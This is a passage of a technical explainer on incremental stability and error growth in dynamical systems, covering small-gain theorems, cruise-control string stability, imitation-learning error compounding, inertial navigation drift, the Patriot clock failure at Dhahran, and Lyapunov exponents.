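This applies to a model if the mismatch is treated as part of the difference between the inputs. A contracting system satisfies the inequality with β(r, t) = K·e^(−ct)·r and γ(s) = K·ℓ·s/c, where K is the overshoot constant and ℓ limits how strongly the input affects the rate of change. Because γ is linear, the γ term in the bound shrinks in proportion to the mismatch.

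Incremental ISS also allows nonlinear gains. With an input u added, the earlier system has rate of change −x³ + u. It does not contract at any fixed rate, but it is still incrementally ISS. Its long-run gain is the cube root of 4s, where s is the size of the input error. An input error of 0.000001 can therefore cause a lasting difference of about 0.016, nearly 16,000 times as large. Reducing the error to a thousandth reduces the difference only to a tenth. An engineer who knows that a system is incrementally ISS, but not what its gain is, can't tell how accurate the model needs to be.

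### A stable system with chaotic behaviour

If a system rests at zero without an input, incremental ISS implies ordinary ISS, since one of the two trajectories can be the one that stays at rest. The reverse does not hold. Picture a weight on a spring that becomes stiffer as it stretches, with a little friction and an outside push u. Its position x and velocity v obey

rate of change of x = v

rate of change of v = −0.05v − x³ + u

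This is a form of the Duffing equation, which engineers use for springs and electrical circuits that respond nonlinearly. Its energy is v²/2 + x⁴/4. As notes from Brown University on the equation show, friction can only reduce the energy when nothing pushes the weight. But friction does nothing at moments when the velocity is zero, so the energy alone does not prove ISS. Adding 0.025xv + 0.000625x² to the energy gives a quantity that is still positive everywhere except at rest, and its rate of change is

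−0.025v² − 0.025x⁴ + u(v + 0.025x)

For a push of limited size, the first two terms outweigh the last one when x or v is large enough. The quantity then falls until the state enters a region around rest, and a weaker push gives a smaller region. The oscillator is therefore ISS.

When the push is 7.5·cos t, the motion is chaotic, and its trajectories settle onto a complicated set of states known as Ueda's attractor. The web page *duffing eqs* gives a calculated value of 0.0999 per unit of time for the largest Lyapunov exponent, the long-run average growth rate of a tiny difference. This is nearly the same as the rate in the first section's growing case, where a was +0.1. At this rate, a steady error of 0.000001 in the model's push would produce a difference of about 1 after roughly 115 units of time, or 18 cycles of the push.

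ISS still keeps the weight within a certain distance of rest. If a safety specification requires only that the spring never stretch beyond a generous limit, ISS may be enough to prove that the system meets it. But ISS barely helps predict where the weight will be at a given time, because the real and predicted positions could each be anywhere in the permitted region.

Even a weak push can produce chaos. Ueda (1980), in *Explosion of Strange Attractors Exhibited by Duffing's Equation*, reports chaotic motion with the same friction and a push of only 0.030 + 0.16·cos t. He pointed out that such equations usually neglect "small uncertain factors" in the real system. When every nearby periodic motion is unstable, he argued, these factors make the real state wander among those motions.

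Testing the oscillator with constant pushes would not reveal any of this, because the weight then always comes to rest where x is the cube root of u. *An observation regarding systems which converge to steady states* (Sontag, 2009) gives a general way to build systems that settle under every constant input but behave chaotically under some repeating ones. The input goes through a filter that blocks constant signals and lets changing ones through, and the filter's output controls the speed of a chaotic system. The chaotic system slows to a stop under a constant input but keeps running when the input is sin t.

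In that construction, where the system stops depends on where it started. Sontag also built a version that always settled at zero in simulations with randomly chosen starting states and constant inputs. It still looked chaotic under the input sin t, although Sontag thought this would be hard to prove. A contracting system cannot behave this way, because a repeating input leads all its trajectories to the same repeating motion.

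### Random noise

The bound δ/c allows for a mismatch that always pushes in the worst direction. Omitted detail often acts more like random noise, whose pushes in different directions partly cancel. But the usual mathematical model of noise is unbounded, so no finite δ can be put into the formula.

Pham, Tabareau and Slotine (2009), in *A Contraction Theory Approach to Stochastic Incremental Stability*, bound the average squared deviation instead. Suppose the noise-free model contracts at rate c in Euclidean distance, and the noise adds variance of at most C per unit of time. Once the effect of the initial difference has faded, the average squared distance between the noisy system and the noise-free model is at most C/(2c). For two noisy copies with independent noise, the bound is C/c, and a simple linear system reaches it.

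The typical deviation is the square root of this average, so it grows more slowly than the bound for a steady push as contraction weakens. Dividing c by 100 multiplies δ/c by 100, but multiplies the square root of C/(2c) by only 10.

A small average deviation does not rule out large deviations. If the root-mean-square deviation is 0.01, the probability that the deviation exceeds 0.1 at any given moment is at most 1%. But over a long enough run, the noise in the linear example will push the deviation past any limit. A safety proof therefore has to state how long the system will run and what probability of failure is acceptable. Noise also makes it harder to use a contraction metric that varies with the state. For such metrics, Tsukamoto and colleagues require the model to contract with an extra margin, which increases with the strength of the noise and with how sharply the metric can vary.

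Koo, Lee and Shim (2026), in *Continuous-Time Stochastic Contraction Induced by Common White Noise*, show that if both copies instead receive the same noise, it can make a system contract on average even if the system would not contract without noise. The distance has to depend on the state, because this effect is impossible when the distance comes from a fixed norm. They also give a counterexample to an earlier published claim that a fixed norm could work.

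Their example is the earlier system with rate of change x − x³, whose stable resting states are −1 and 1. They apply the same noise to both copies of the system and use a distance that gives differences between states near zero up to 3.5 times as much weight as differences between states far from zero. The average distance then shrinks at a rate of at least 0.25, with an overshoot constant of 3.5. Intuitively, the noise keeps moving both copies out of the region where they separate and eventually carries them toward the same resting state.

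Koo and colleagues also derive an incremental ISS bound. If one copy receives an extra constant push δ, the average distance between the copies eventually falls to 14δ or less. There is no such bound without noise, because a copy that starts exactly at zero stays there unless pushed, and any positive push, however small, moves it to a point near 1. The bound with noise limits only the average distance. For δ = 0.01, it is 0.14, which would allow the copies to be in opposite wells, about 2 apart, up to 7% of the time.

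The average difference between two copies of a system can even move in the opposite direction from the difference in individual runs. Suppose noise multiplies the difference by random factors, with an average growth rate of 0.1 and a noise strength of 1. The formulas that Koo and colleagues give for such systems imply that the difference shrinks to zero in almost every run, but its average grows exponentially because a few runs have very large differences before they shrink.

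A coarse model can benefit from common noise only if it receives the same noise as the real system, for instance because someone measures the waves and feeds the measurements into the model. If the noise comes from detail that the model omits, the model doesn't receive it, and the bounds of Pham and colleagues apply. Those bounds require the model to contract without help from noise.

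## When do connected stable parts stay stable together?

When the omitted detail responds to the variables that the model keeps, the mismatch depends on the deviation, which depends in turn on the mismatch, so nobody can state a limit on one without a limit on the other. Feedback of this kind can make a system unstable even when each of its parts is stable. For example:

rate of change of x₁ = −x₁ + 2·x₂

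rate of change of x₂ = −x₂ + 2·x₁

If either variable stays constant, the other settles. But when both can change, their sum grows exponentially at rate 1. A lasting difference of 1 in x₂ causes a difference of 2 in x₁, which in turn causes a difference of 4 in x₂.

### The small-gain theorem for two parts

A part's gain limits how much its outputs can differ for a given difference in its inputs. For a contracting part, the gain is ℓ/c, the strength of the input's effect divided by the contraction rate. Both gains in the example are 2. The *small-gain condition* requires a difference to shrink each time it goes round the loop. For two parts with gains γ₁ and γ₂, this means γ₁ × γ₂ < 1. George Zames proved in 1966 that a loop of two stable parts is stable if it meets this condition.

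The same reasoning bounds the deviation. Suppose the gains are 0.5 and 1.5, and a model omits a mismatch of up to 0.01 in each equation:

rate of change of x₁ = −x₁ + 0.5·x₂ + d₁

rate of change of x₂ = −x₂ + 1.5·x₁ + d₂

Let the model start in the right state, and let D₁ and D₂ be the largest deviations in x₁ and x₂ up to some time.

1. The first equation gives D₁ ≤ 0.5·D₂ + 0.01.
2. The second gives D₂ ≤ 1.5·D₁ + 0.01.
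3. Putting the second into the first gives D₁ ≤ 0.75·D₁ + 0.015.
4. Therefore 0.25·D₁ ≤ 0.015, so D₁ ≤ 0.06. By step 2, D₂ ≤ 0.1.

If x₁ had no effect on x₂, the bound on D₁ would be 0.015. The feedback multiplies it by 1/(1 − 0.75) = 4. Raising the second gain from 1.5 to 1.9 brings the product of the gains to 0.95 and the multiplier to 20, so the bound on D₁ becomes 0.3. If the second gain is 2, the product is 1 and step 3 becomes D₁ ≤ D₁ + 0.015. Every value of D₁ satisfies this, so it gives no bound. A constant mismatch does in fact make this system drift without limit.

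The connected pair also recovers more slowly than its parts. Each part alone shrinks a difference at rate 1, but the pair shrinks it at a rate of about 0.13 when the product of the gains is 0.75, and about 0.025 when it is 0.95.

Jouffroy proved the corresponding theorem for contracting systems in *A Simple Extension of Contraction Theory to Study Incremental Stability Properties*. If each part contracts and the product of the gains is below 1, the whole system contracts. The factor 1/(1 − γ₁γ₂) appears there too and multiplies the effect of differences in the starting state.

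### Omitted variables that push back

Let x₁ be a coarse variable and x₂ an omitted one. A coarse model doesn't track x₂, so it must assume a value for it, such as a typical one. D₂ is the distance between the real x₂ and the assumed value. The 0.01 in step 2 is the error the assumed value would have even if the model predicted x₁ perfectly. The rest of the calculation is unchanged, and the model's prediction of x₁ is never off by more than 0.06.

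This removes the circularity because the modeller doesn't have to assume beforehand that the real state stays near the prediction. The modeller does need to know how strongly each group of variables affects the other.

The small-gain condition also explains why an omitted coupling ε·x₁ makes the earlier two-variable example unstable once ε exceeds 0.02. The gain of x₁ is 100 and the gain of x₂ is ε/2, so their product, 50ε, reaches 1 when ε = 0.02.

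The calculation requires the omitted variables to have a finite gain. Chaotic variables usually don't have one, since two copies that receive the same coarse inputs still move apart. A modeller can then return to the earlier method and look for a bound on the variables' total effect that holds in every state.

### Why the gains must be incremental

Many small-gain theorems use an ordinary gain, which compares the size of a part's output with the size of its input, both relative to zero. Like ordinary ISS, this limits the distance from rest, not the distance between two trajectories. Consider

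rate of change of x = −x + 0.5·z·sin(100·z)

rate of change of z = −z + x + u

The sine term is never larger than half of z, so the ordinary gains are 0.5 and 1, and their product is 0.5. If u is constant at 1, a system that starts at zero never has a z beyond 2. But it has about 40 resting states in that range, roughly half of them stable, and two nearly identical copies can settle in different ones. How a small difference between the copies changes depends on the slope of the sine term, which reaches about 50 near z = 1.

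An *incremental gain* bounds the output difference for any pair of inputs, so it accounts for this slope. *A homotopy theorem for incremental stability* (2024) includes a version of the classical theorem for such gains. If the product of the gains is below 1, the loop has exactly one response to each input of finite total energy.

### Gains that change with the size of the difference

Some parts amplify small differences much more than large ones, so a single number describes their gain badly. In 1994, Zhong-Ping Jiang, Andrew Teel and Laurent Praly extended the small-gain theorem to ISS systems whose gains are functions. Suppose the second part turns a difference of size r into one of size γ₂(r), and the first part turns that into one of size γ₁(γ₂(r)). Their theorem requires γ₁(γ₂(r)) to be smaller than r for every r above zero.

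Shrinking every difference on each trip around the loop is enough to keep the parts stable together when each part responds to the larger of its two disturbances, the feedback and the outside input. When their effects add up, *A Small-Gain Theorem with Applications to Input/Output Systems* (Ingalls and Sontag, 2018) requires an extra margin. Suppose a difference r comes back as r²/(1 + r). It always shrinks, but only by r/(1 + r), which is less than 1. If a mismatch adds 1 on every trip, the difference can grow forever.

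Ingalls and Sontag also allow the condition to fail for differences below some size r₀. Differences then eventually fall to at most 3·r₀ if nothing else disturbs the system. The following pair shows why they may not fall to zero:

rate of change of x = −x³ + 0.0001·z

rate of change of z = −z + x

The gain of z is 1. The gain of x is a cube root, as in the previous section, so a difference r returns as the cube root of 0.0004·r, which is smaller than r only when r is above 0.02. The system has stable resting states at x = 0.01 and x = −0.01, so two copies that start just on either side of zero end up 0.02 apart. This gap is harmless if the safety specification tolerates errors of 0.1.

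### What the condition ignores

The small-gain condition is sufficient for stability but not necessary. It uses only the sizes of the effects and discards their signs. Change one sign in the worked example, so that x₂ pushes x₁ down instead of up:

rate of change of x₁ = −x₁ − 0.5·x₂ + d₁

The loop now opposes any change in x₁, and constant mismatches of 0.01 shift x₁ by at most 0.0086 instead of 0.06. With this sign, the pair would be stable even if both gains were 10 and their product was 100. Most engineered control loops rely on opposing feedback, and many have large gains.

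The small-gain bound ignores the sign of the feedback, so it holds for a delay of any length. A delay can turn opposing feedback into reinforcing feedback, because the correction arrives after the error has changed direction. The bound holds even then because it uses only the largest difference so far, which a delay doesn't alter.

The small-gain condition combines the worst-case amplification of each part, even if one part amplifies only slow changes and the other only fast ones. Engineers can use more information about the parts to prove stability in such cases. One alternative is *incremental passivity*, which requires the output difference, on balance, to point in the same direction as the input difference. *A rolled-off passivity theorem* (2021) covers some loops that meet neither the passivity nor the small-gain condition.

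### Networks

With more than two parts, it isn't enough to check that each loop shrinks differences on its own. Suppose each of three parts has a gain of 0.6 from each of the other two. A difference shrinks to 0.36 of its size around any loop of two parts, and to 0.216 around a loop of all three. But each part receives differences from both of the others, so if all three are off by 1, each is next off by 0.6 + 0.6 = 1.2, and the error grows.

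The general test uses a matrix whose entry in row i and column j is the gain from part j to part i. Multiplying a list of differences by this matrix gives the differences they cause one step further on. The effects die out if the matrix's *spectral radius*, the largest absolute value of its eigenvalues, is below 1. It is 1.2 for the three parts above and would be 0.8 if the gains were 0.4. For two parts, it is the square root of the product of the gains, so the test is again whether that product is below 1.

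*An ISS Small-Gain Theorem for General Networks* extended this condition to nonlinear gains. *Small gain theorems for large scale systems* (2009) uses the condition to construct a Lyapunov function for the whole network from those of its parts, with neural networks as one application. Either way, an engineer can analyse each part separately and then needs only the parts' gains to analyse the whole network.

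Some networks change size as members join and leave. Mironchenko, Kawan and Glück (2020) treat them as infinite networks in *Nonlinear small-gain theorems for input-to-state stability of infinite interconnections*. For linear gains, the small-gain condition is again a spectral radius below 1. Treating the network as infinite matters most for chains.

### Chains without loops

In a chain, each part affects only the next one. No part's effect returns to it, so the spectral radius of a finite chain's gain matrix is zero whatever the gains are. Jouffroy shows that a chain of contracting parts contracts if each part responds to the one before it with a finite gain.

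Differences can still become very large along the chain. With a gain of 1.1 per link, a difference of 1 at the start can become 1.1⁵⁰ ≈ 117 after 50 links. With a gain of 0.9, it shrinks to about 0.005. If the model also omits an effect that adds 0.01 at each of 50 parts, the total deviation at the last part can reach 11.6 with a gain of 1.1, but never exceeds 0.1 with a gain of 0.9. The theory for infinite networks distinguishes these two cases, since the spectral radius of an endless chain is its gain per link.

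Cars in a lane form such a chain. *Adaptive cruise control* holds a set speed and slows the car when necessary to keep a gap to the car ahead. A line of cars is *string stable* if a disturbance shrinks as it passes from one car to the next. This is harder than making a single car settle behind a steady leader. *Understanding Collective Stability of ACC Systems* (Korbmacher, Khound and Tordeux, 2025) gives a simple case in which each car adjusts its speed towards a value that depends on the gap. A single car settles however slowly it adjusts, but the line is string stable only if the time gap between cars is at least twice the adjustment time.

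Gunter, Gloudemans and colleagues (2019), in *Are commercially implemented adaptive cruise control systems string stable?*, tested seven 2018 car models from two manufacturers. They recorded more than 1,200 miles of driving and fitted a mathematical model to each car's behaviour. All seven fitted models were string unstable at both the shortest and the longest following distance.

They then drove seven identical cars behind a leader that slowed from 50 to 44 mph. Each car braked harder than the one ahead. The last one slowed by 25 mph, which took it below the minimum speed for its cruise control, and the cruise control switched off. The 6 mph dip had grown about fourfold, or by an average factor of 1.23 per car.

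The numbers fitted to this car imply a peak gain of about 1.28, for speed waves that repeat roughly every 35 seconds. Waves that repeat in less than about 19 seconds shrink. This may help explain an earlier result in *Model based string stability of adaptive cruise control systems using field data* (Gunter, Janssen and colleagues, 2019), where the fitted models of a 2015 electric car were string unstable, but moderately long lines of simulated cars still damped some disturbances.

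The fitted model also underestimated the slowdown. In simulation, the last of the seven cars slowed only to just under 34 mph. A small error in the gain per car has a large effect after seven cars, so a model that predicts one car well may predict a line of them badly.

Later tests mostly gave the same result. Korbmacher and colleagues review experiments with five cars in Sweden, ten in Hungary and seven on public roads, and conclude that commercial systems are not string stable. They attribute this to slow responses, which manufacturers choose for comfort. Results on following distance conflict, since one analysis of several experiments found that longer gaps promoted string stability. In an older test with four cars, adding wireless communication between them made an unstable system string stable.

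The comparison with human drivers is less clear. *Driving Towards Stability and Efficiency* (2024) estimates gains car by car from the Swedish and Hungarian data. The cruise control was string unstable, while 87.5% of the gain estimates for manual driving were below 1. But Korbmacher and colleagues describe other experiments in which human drivers also amplify disturbances. In one, 22 people drove round a circular track at an even spacing, and a traffic jam formed without any obstacle.

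On a circular track, the chain of cars becomes a loop, and the loop's gain for any wave is the product of all the cars' gains. One car that damps strongly can therefore offset many that amplify slightly. In a similar experiment with 21 cars, traffic became noticeably smoother when a single car switched to automatic control that kept a long gap.

### A learned controller as part of the loop

A controller and the system it controls also form a loop. In *imitation learning*, a computer learns a controller from recordings of an expert. The learned controller usually makes small errors. Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025), in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, proved that the effects of these errors may not stay small, even if the system is exponentially incrementally ISS both on its own and under the expert's control.

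Their proof uses two systems that the recordings cannot tell apart. With one choice of parameter, the first variable changes at each step as follows, where u is the controller's action:

System A: next x₁ = 1.2·x₁ + 0.3·x₂ + u

System B: next x₁ = −0.95·x₁ + 0.3·x₂ + u

Both systems are stable without control. In system A, x₁ would grow by 20% per step on its own, but it pushes x₂ down, which pulls x₁ back. In both systems, the expert's action includes −0.3·x₂ to cancel the effect of x₂. The expert also corrects any error in x₁, with −1.2·x₁ in system A and +0.95·x₁ in system B. But x₁ is zero throughout these recordings, so that correction never appears in them.

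The learner copies −0.3·x₂ and has to guess the rest, say a·x₁. Each step then multiplies an error in x₁ by 1.2 + a in system A or by −0.95 + a in system B. The safest choice is a = −0.125, which gives 1.075 in A and −1.075 in B. The error grows by 7.5% per step in both systems, or about 1,400-fold in 100 steps. In system A, copying the expert has removed the feedback through x₂ that kept the system stable.

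The first error in x₁ comes from another region, where the expert follows a complicated rule that the learner can only approximate. In the general theorem, the learner's error in operation over H steps is, up to a cap, at least a constant times 1.05ᴴ times the error achievable on the expert's recordings. For 100 steps, 1.05ᴴ is about 130. This is a worst-case result, meaning that for every learning method of a certain kind, some problem in the family produces such errors.

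The theorem covers controllers that respond smoothly to the current state, have no memory, and add no randomness that depends on the state. It also assumes that the learner doesn't know the system's equations. A learner that knew them could consider only controllers that keep the system stable. Simchowitz and colleagues show that its error in operation would then be at most a fixed multiple of its error on the recordings, however long the task. This bound relies on the system being stable under the learned controller, which stability under the expert does not guarantee.

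In simulations of a system built for the proof, a standard learned controller performed worse in operation as training continued, even though its error on held-out recordings kept falling. Random actions did better than any of the learned controllers because the system was stable without control.

In *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning*, Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues (2025) analysed two remedies that roboticists already use. The first is *action chunking*, in which the controller plans a sequence of actions and carries out several of them before it measures the state again. If the system is stable on its own, existing errors shrink during that time. With long enough chunks, errors shrink from one measurement to the next, as in the small-gain condition, and the total error no longer grows exponentially with the length of the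 task. Planning several actions ahead doesn't help if the controller measures the state again after each one.

Chunking isn't enough if the system is unstable without control. Simchowitz and colleagues proved that, for such systems, no method that learns only from the expert's ordinary recordings can always avoid exponential growth. Zhang and colleagues instead add random noise to the expert's actions as the system carries them out, so that the recordings show how the expert recovers. They still train the controller on the actions the expert intended. They also keep some recordings without noise, because a controller trained only on noisy ones can retain an error that depends on the amount of noise, however many recordings it has.

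## What happens when differences neither shrink nor multiply?

A system is *marginally stable* when the differences between its trajectories neither decay nor grow exponentially. With one variable, this is the earlier case a = 0, in which only a persistent mismatch builds up. With several variables, even a one-off difference can grow, because one variable may accumulate the error in another. It then grows like a power of time. Take an object moving along a straight track:

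rate of change of position = velocity

rate of change of velocity = acceleration

Two copies that start 1 metre apart with the same velocity stay 1 metre apart. If their velocities differ by 1 metre per second, they are 3,600 metres apart after an hour. A persistent mismatch in acceleration makes the position error grow faster, with the square of time, because the mismatch is integrated twice.

### An inertial navigator

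Aircraft, submarines and missiles can find their position this way without any outside signal. An *inertial navigator* measures acceleration with accelerometers and rotation with gyroscopes. Its computer adds up the accelerations to get velocity, and the velocities to get position. If an accelerometer has a *bias*, a constant error in its reading, the position error after time t is ½ × bias × t² (Woodman, 2007, *An introduction to inertial navigation*). A bias of 0.0001 m/s², about a hundred-thousandth of gravity, gives an error of 18 centimetres after a minute and about 650 metres after an hour.

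Reducing the bias to a thousandth would make the navigator usable for about 32 times as long, since the time to reach a given error is inversely proportional to the square root of the bias. Random noise does less harm than a bias because it partly cancels. Woodman shows that independent errors in each accelerometer reading produce a typical position error that grows as t^1.5. Even when the sensor error stays within fixed limits, its integral still grows, according to *Inertial Error Integration*, course material from the US Air Force Academy.

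Gyroscope errors are usually worse. If the computed vertical is off by 0.05 degrees, about 0.0086 m/s² of gravity appears as horizontal acceleration, which is 86 times the bias in the example. A constant gyroscope bias makes this tilt grow steadily, so the position error at first grows with the cube of time. Woodman took 500 one-minute recordings from a small motion sensor lying still. On average, the computed position drifted 153 metres, less than 2 of them vertically. Replacing the accelerometer readings with their true values barely reduced the drift.

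Over longer periods, the curvature of the Earth limits part of the error. As the computed position moves away from the true one, the computed direction of "down" turns with it, and the resulting error in the gravity correction pushes the computed position back. USAFA's *Block 2 — Inertial Error Growth and State Propagation* gives the period of this oscillation as 84.4 minutes. With this effect included, the bias of 0.0001 m/s² causes a horizontal error of about 80 metres after an hour and never more than 130 metres. But a gyroscope that drifts by 0.01 degrees per hour still adds an average of about 1.1 kilometres of position error per hour, the distance that 0.01 degrees spans along the Earth's surface. USAFA recommends drift tests of at least 85 minutes, because the result of a shorter test depends on where in the oscillation it ends.

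### The Patriot failure at Dhahran

On 25 February 1991, during the Gulf War, an Iraqi Scud missile hit a US Army barracks at Dhahran in Saudi Arabia and killed 28 American soldiers. A Patriot battery, which uses radar to guide interceptor missiles, was protecting the nearby air base but did not engage the Scud. *Patriot Missile Defense* (1992), a report by the US General Accounting Office, traced the failure to how the battery's computer handled time.

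The computer counted time in whole tenths of a second. To predict where a Scud would appear next, it converted this count into seconds, using numbers only 24 bits long. One tenth has no exact binary form, just as one third has no exact decimal form, so the result was slightly wrong. GAO's figures imply an error of about 0.000000095 seconds for every tenth of a second on the clock. Skeel's *Roundoff Error and the Patriot Missile* describes the converted values as truncated, meaning the extra digits were cut off. The error therefore always had the same sign and grew in proportion to the running time.

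After first detecting a missile, the radar looked for it only within a *range gate*, a window around the predicted position. GAO calculated how far the clock error moved this window:

| Hours of continuous running | Clock error (seconds) | Shift of the window (metres) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0034 | 7 |
| 8 | 0.0275 | 55 |
| 20 | 0.0687 | 137 |
| 100 | 0.3433 | 687 |

After about 20 hours, the window had shifted by half its width and the system could no longer track a Scud. The battery at Dhahran had been running for over 100 hours. If each tenth of a second had been as likely to come out too long as too short, the 3.6 million errors in 100 hours would typically have added up to about 0.0002 seconds, and the window would have moved by less than half a metre.

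The Patriot's designers had expected it to move often and run for only a few hours in one place. Restarting it took 60 to 90 seconds and reset the clock to zero. On 11 February, the Army's Patriot office received Israeli data showing a 20% shift after 8 hours. It changed the software, but according to GAO it did not use the data to work out how long a battery could safely run. On 21 February it warned users about "very long run times" but did not say how many hours that meant. The new software reached Dhahran on 26 February, the day after the attack.

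A small error per step therefore gave no protection unless the number of steps was limited. In a marginal system, a bound on the mismatch gives a safe running time, and someone has to calculate that time and make sure operators keep to it.

### Orbits and oscillators

Systems without friction are often marginally stable. For a weight on an ideal spring, with suitable units,

rate of change of x = v

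rate of change of v = −x

Every swing takes the same time, however wide it is, so the straight-line distance in x and v between two copies never changes. Orbits behave differently because a larger orbit takes longer. If one satellite circles the Earth 1 metre higher than another, it falls behind by 3π (about 9.4) metres on every orbit. In a low orbit, that comes to nearly 150 metres a day. The gap grows in proportion to time until the two satellites are on opposite sides of the Earth.

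The effect of a persistent mismatch depends on its form. A constant extra push δ on the spring shifts its resting position, and the deviation never exceeds 2δ. But a push of δ·cos t matches the spring's natural frequency and produces an oscillation whose amplitude grows as δt/2, without limit. For a satellite, steady drag is enough to make the position error keep growing. Suppose a model leaves out air resistance that lowers the orbit by 1 metre a day. A satellite moves faster in a lower orbit, so after 30 days it is about 66 kilometres ahead of the prediction, although its height is wrong by only 30 metres.

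### Networks that agree on the wrong value

The spring is an example of a *weakly contracting* system, in which the distance between two trajectories never grows but need not shrink. In terms of the logarithmic norm, the condition is μ(J) ≤ 0 instead of μ(J) ≤ −c. Jafarpour, Cisneros-Velarde and Bullo (2020), in *Weak and Semi-Contraction for Network Systems and Diffusively-Coupled Oscillators*, proved that if the equations of such a system do not change with time, either it has a resting state and every trajectory is bounded, or it has no resting state and every trajectory is unbounded. Trajectories are bounded in the first case because none can get further from the resting state than it was at the start.

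A small mismatch can move a system from the first group to the second. Suppose two clocks keep adjusting towards each other. Let x₁ and x₂ be their errors in seconds, and b₁ and b₂ the amounts they would gain per hour on their own:

rate of change of x₁ = x₂ − x₁ + b₁

rate of change of x₂ = x₁ − x₂ + b₂

If b₁ and b₂ are zero, the clocks settle on a common time and stay there. If b₁ is 0.01, they still settle to within 0.005 seconds of each other, because the difference between them shrinks at rate 2. But their average gains 0.005 seconds per hour. After a year, both clocks are about 44 seconds fast, and comparing them would reveal almost none of that error.

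Jafarpour and colleagues show that in larger networks of this kind, the common value also drifts without limit unless a weighted average of the individual errors is exactly zero. The weights depend on which members influence which. If the second clock follows the first but the first doesn't follow the second, only the first clock's error has any weight.

The disagreement between the clocks shrinks because the network is *semi-contracting*: it contracts in a measure of distance that ignores some differences, here any shift common to all the clocks. Semi-contraction alone puts no limit on the ignored differences. Jafarpour and colleagues give this example:

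rate of change of x₁ = −x₁

rate of change of x₂ = x₁·x₂²

If distance counts only x₁, the system contracts at rate 1. Suppose three copies start with x₁ = 1 but different values of x₂. If x₂ starts at 0.99, it levels off at 99. If it starts at 1, it grows exponentially, and if it starts at 1.01, it becomes infinite after about 4.6 units of time. Until then, all three copies have exactly the same x₁. The clock network is also weakly contracting, which rules out this kind of growth and leaves only the slow drift of the average.

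Some weakly contracting systems converge. Jafarpour and colleagues proved that if every eigenvalue of the Jacobian at a resting state of such a system has a negative real part, all trajectories end up there. Bullo and colleagues describe a neural network of this type that reconstructs an image from a small number of components. It contracts at a definite rate only near its resting state, but it still converges because distances between trajectories never grow elsewhere.

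In such a system, the deviation can grow for a long time before it shrinks. The system described earlier moves towards zero at speed 1 when it is more than 1 from zero, and at a speed equal to its distance when it is closer. If the model and the real system both start at 100, and the model omits a constant outward push of 0.5, the deviation grows to almost 50 before it falls back to 0.5. If the omitted push is 1.1, the real system never comes back towards zero.

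### Why the marginal case is fragile

Marginal stability often requires two effects to balance exactly, and an arbitrarily small change to the equations can upset the balance. Adding a little friction to the spring makes differences between its motions shrink, while adding a little energy with each swing makes its oscillations grow exponentially. Boffetta and colleagues describe the marginal case as not structurally stable, meaning that the outcome depends strongly on the particular change.

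Such a change may be far too small to find by testing. If the mismatch is 0.000001 per second and a is −0.0000001, zero or +0.0000001 per second, the difference after a day is between 0.086 and 0.087 in all three cases. After a year, it is about 10 when a is negative, 32 when a is zero and 225 when a is positive.

A computer simulation can also add growth or shrinkage that the real spring doesn't have. Suppose a program simulates the spring in steps of 0.01 time units, using the rates of change at the start of each step. Each step makes the swing very slightly wider, and after 1,000 time units the swing is about 148 times too wide. If the program uses the rates at the end of each step instead, the swing shrinks by the same factor.

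In the navigator, the change comes from gravity, which the straight-track calculation treats as constant. Horizontally, gravity's changing direction turns the growing error into an oscillation. Vertically, gravity amplifies the error because it weakens with height. If the computed height is too great, the computer subtracts too little gravity, and the computed height rises further above the true height. An error of 1 metre grows to about 3.6 kilometres in 84 minutes, so aircraft need an altimeter or some other measurement of height to limit it.

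A symmetry makes some marginal systems less fragile. As long as the two clocks respond only to the difference between them, moving both forward by a minute does not change how they adjust. However strongly they respond, the error they share cannot decay unless the pair is linked to something outside it.

### Correcting the drift

If one of the clocks also adjusts towards an accurate time signal, the pair contracts. Navigators correct their drift in the same way. In a one-dimensional example, PSAS's *INS Aiding and Error Analysis in 1-D*, from a rocketry group at Portland State University, combines an accelerometer with a noisy measurement of position once per second. A simplified version with continuous measurements shows why this works. Let p be the error in position, s the error in velocity and b the accelerometer's bias:

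rate of change of p = s − 0.2·p

rate of change of s = b − 0.01·p

The two terms with p are the corrections. The computer compares its estimated position with the measured one and uses the discrepancy to adjust both position and velocity. Both eigenvalues are now −0.1, so old errors fade within a few minutes. With the bias of 0.0001 m/s², the position error settles at 1 centimetre instead of reaching 650 metres in an hour.

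The result cannot be more accurate than the measurement. If the measured position is always 5 metres too far north, the computed position will be too. Stronger corrections reduce the effect of the bias but pass on more measurement noise.

The correction must also cover every variable that drifts. Suppose an accelerometer has a bias of 0.02 m/s² and a perfect measurement resets the position every 30 seconds, but nothing corrects the velocity. The position error just before the first three resets is 9, 27 and 45 metres, and it passes 2 kilometres within the hour. Measuring something other than position can still help. In Woodman's tests, using magnetometers to correct the orientation cut the average position error after a minute from over 150 metres to about 5. Since nothing in that system measured position, the remaining error could still accumulate.

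When the corrections stop, the system becomes marginal again. In the example with continuous measurements, the navigator starts the outage with a position error of 1 centimetre and a velocity error of 2 millimetres per second. An hour later, it is off by about 655 metres, slightly more than if it had started with no error. The corrections removed the accumulated error but not the bias that caused it. A better navigator also uses the measurements to estimate the bias and subtract it, which slows the drift during an outage. However, Woodman notes that the bias of such sensors wanders, so the estimate goes out of date. Without a bias estimate, a proof that allows a position error of 100 metres on the straight track can cover an outage of at most 23 minutes.

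## How fast do tiny differences grow in a chaotic system?

Unlike the errors in a marginal system, small errors in a chaotic one grow exponentially, at an average rate equal to the largest Lyapunov exponent, λ. To define it exactly, start two copies of the system a distance δ₀ apart and let δ(t) be the distance between them at time t. Then

λ = limit of (1/t) × ln(δ(t)/δ₀)

first as δ₀ shrinks to zero and then as t grows. The order matters. With a fixed δ₀, the distance would stop growing once it was as large as the region in which the system moves, and the limit would come out as zero.

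A system that contracts at rate c has a Lyapunov exponent of −c or less. The overshoot constant K does not affect this bound, because ln(K)/t goes to zero as t grows. A positive exponent therefore rules out contraction in every metric with a finite overshoot constant.

While the distance is small, it is roughly δ₀e^(λt). Setting this equal to the *tolerance* Δ, the largest error the user can accept, and solving for t gives

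prediction time = (1/λ) × ln(Δ/δ₀)

Take the Lorenz equations, in which the meteorologist Edward Lorenz in 1963 reduced the motion of a fluid heated from below to three variables:

rate of change of x = 10(y − x)

rate of change of y = 28x − y − xz

rate of change of z = xy − (8/3)z

Here x measures how fast the fluid circulates, and y and z describe temperature differences within it. Boffetta, Giuliani and colleagues, in *An extension of the Lyapunov analysis for the predictability problem*, give an exponent of about 0.905. At that rate, an error of one millionth takes about 15.3 time units to grow to 1. Measuring the starting state a thousand times more accurately extends the prediction to 22.9 units, a gain of 7.6, and the next thousandfold improvement adds another 7.6.

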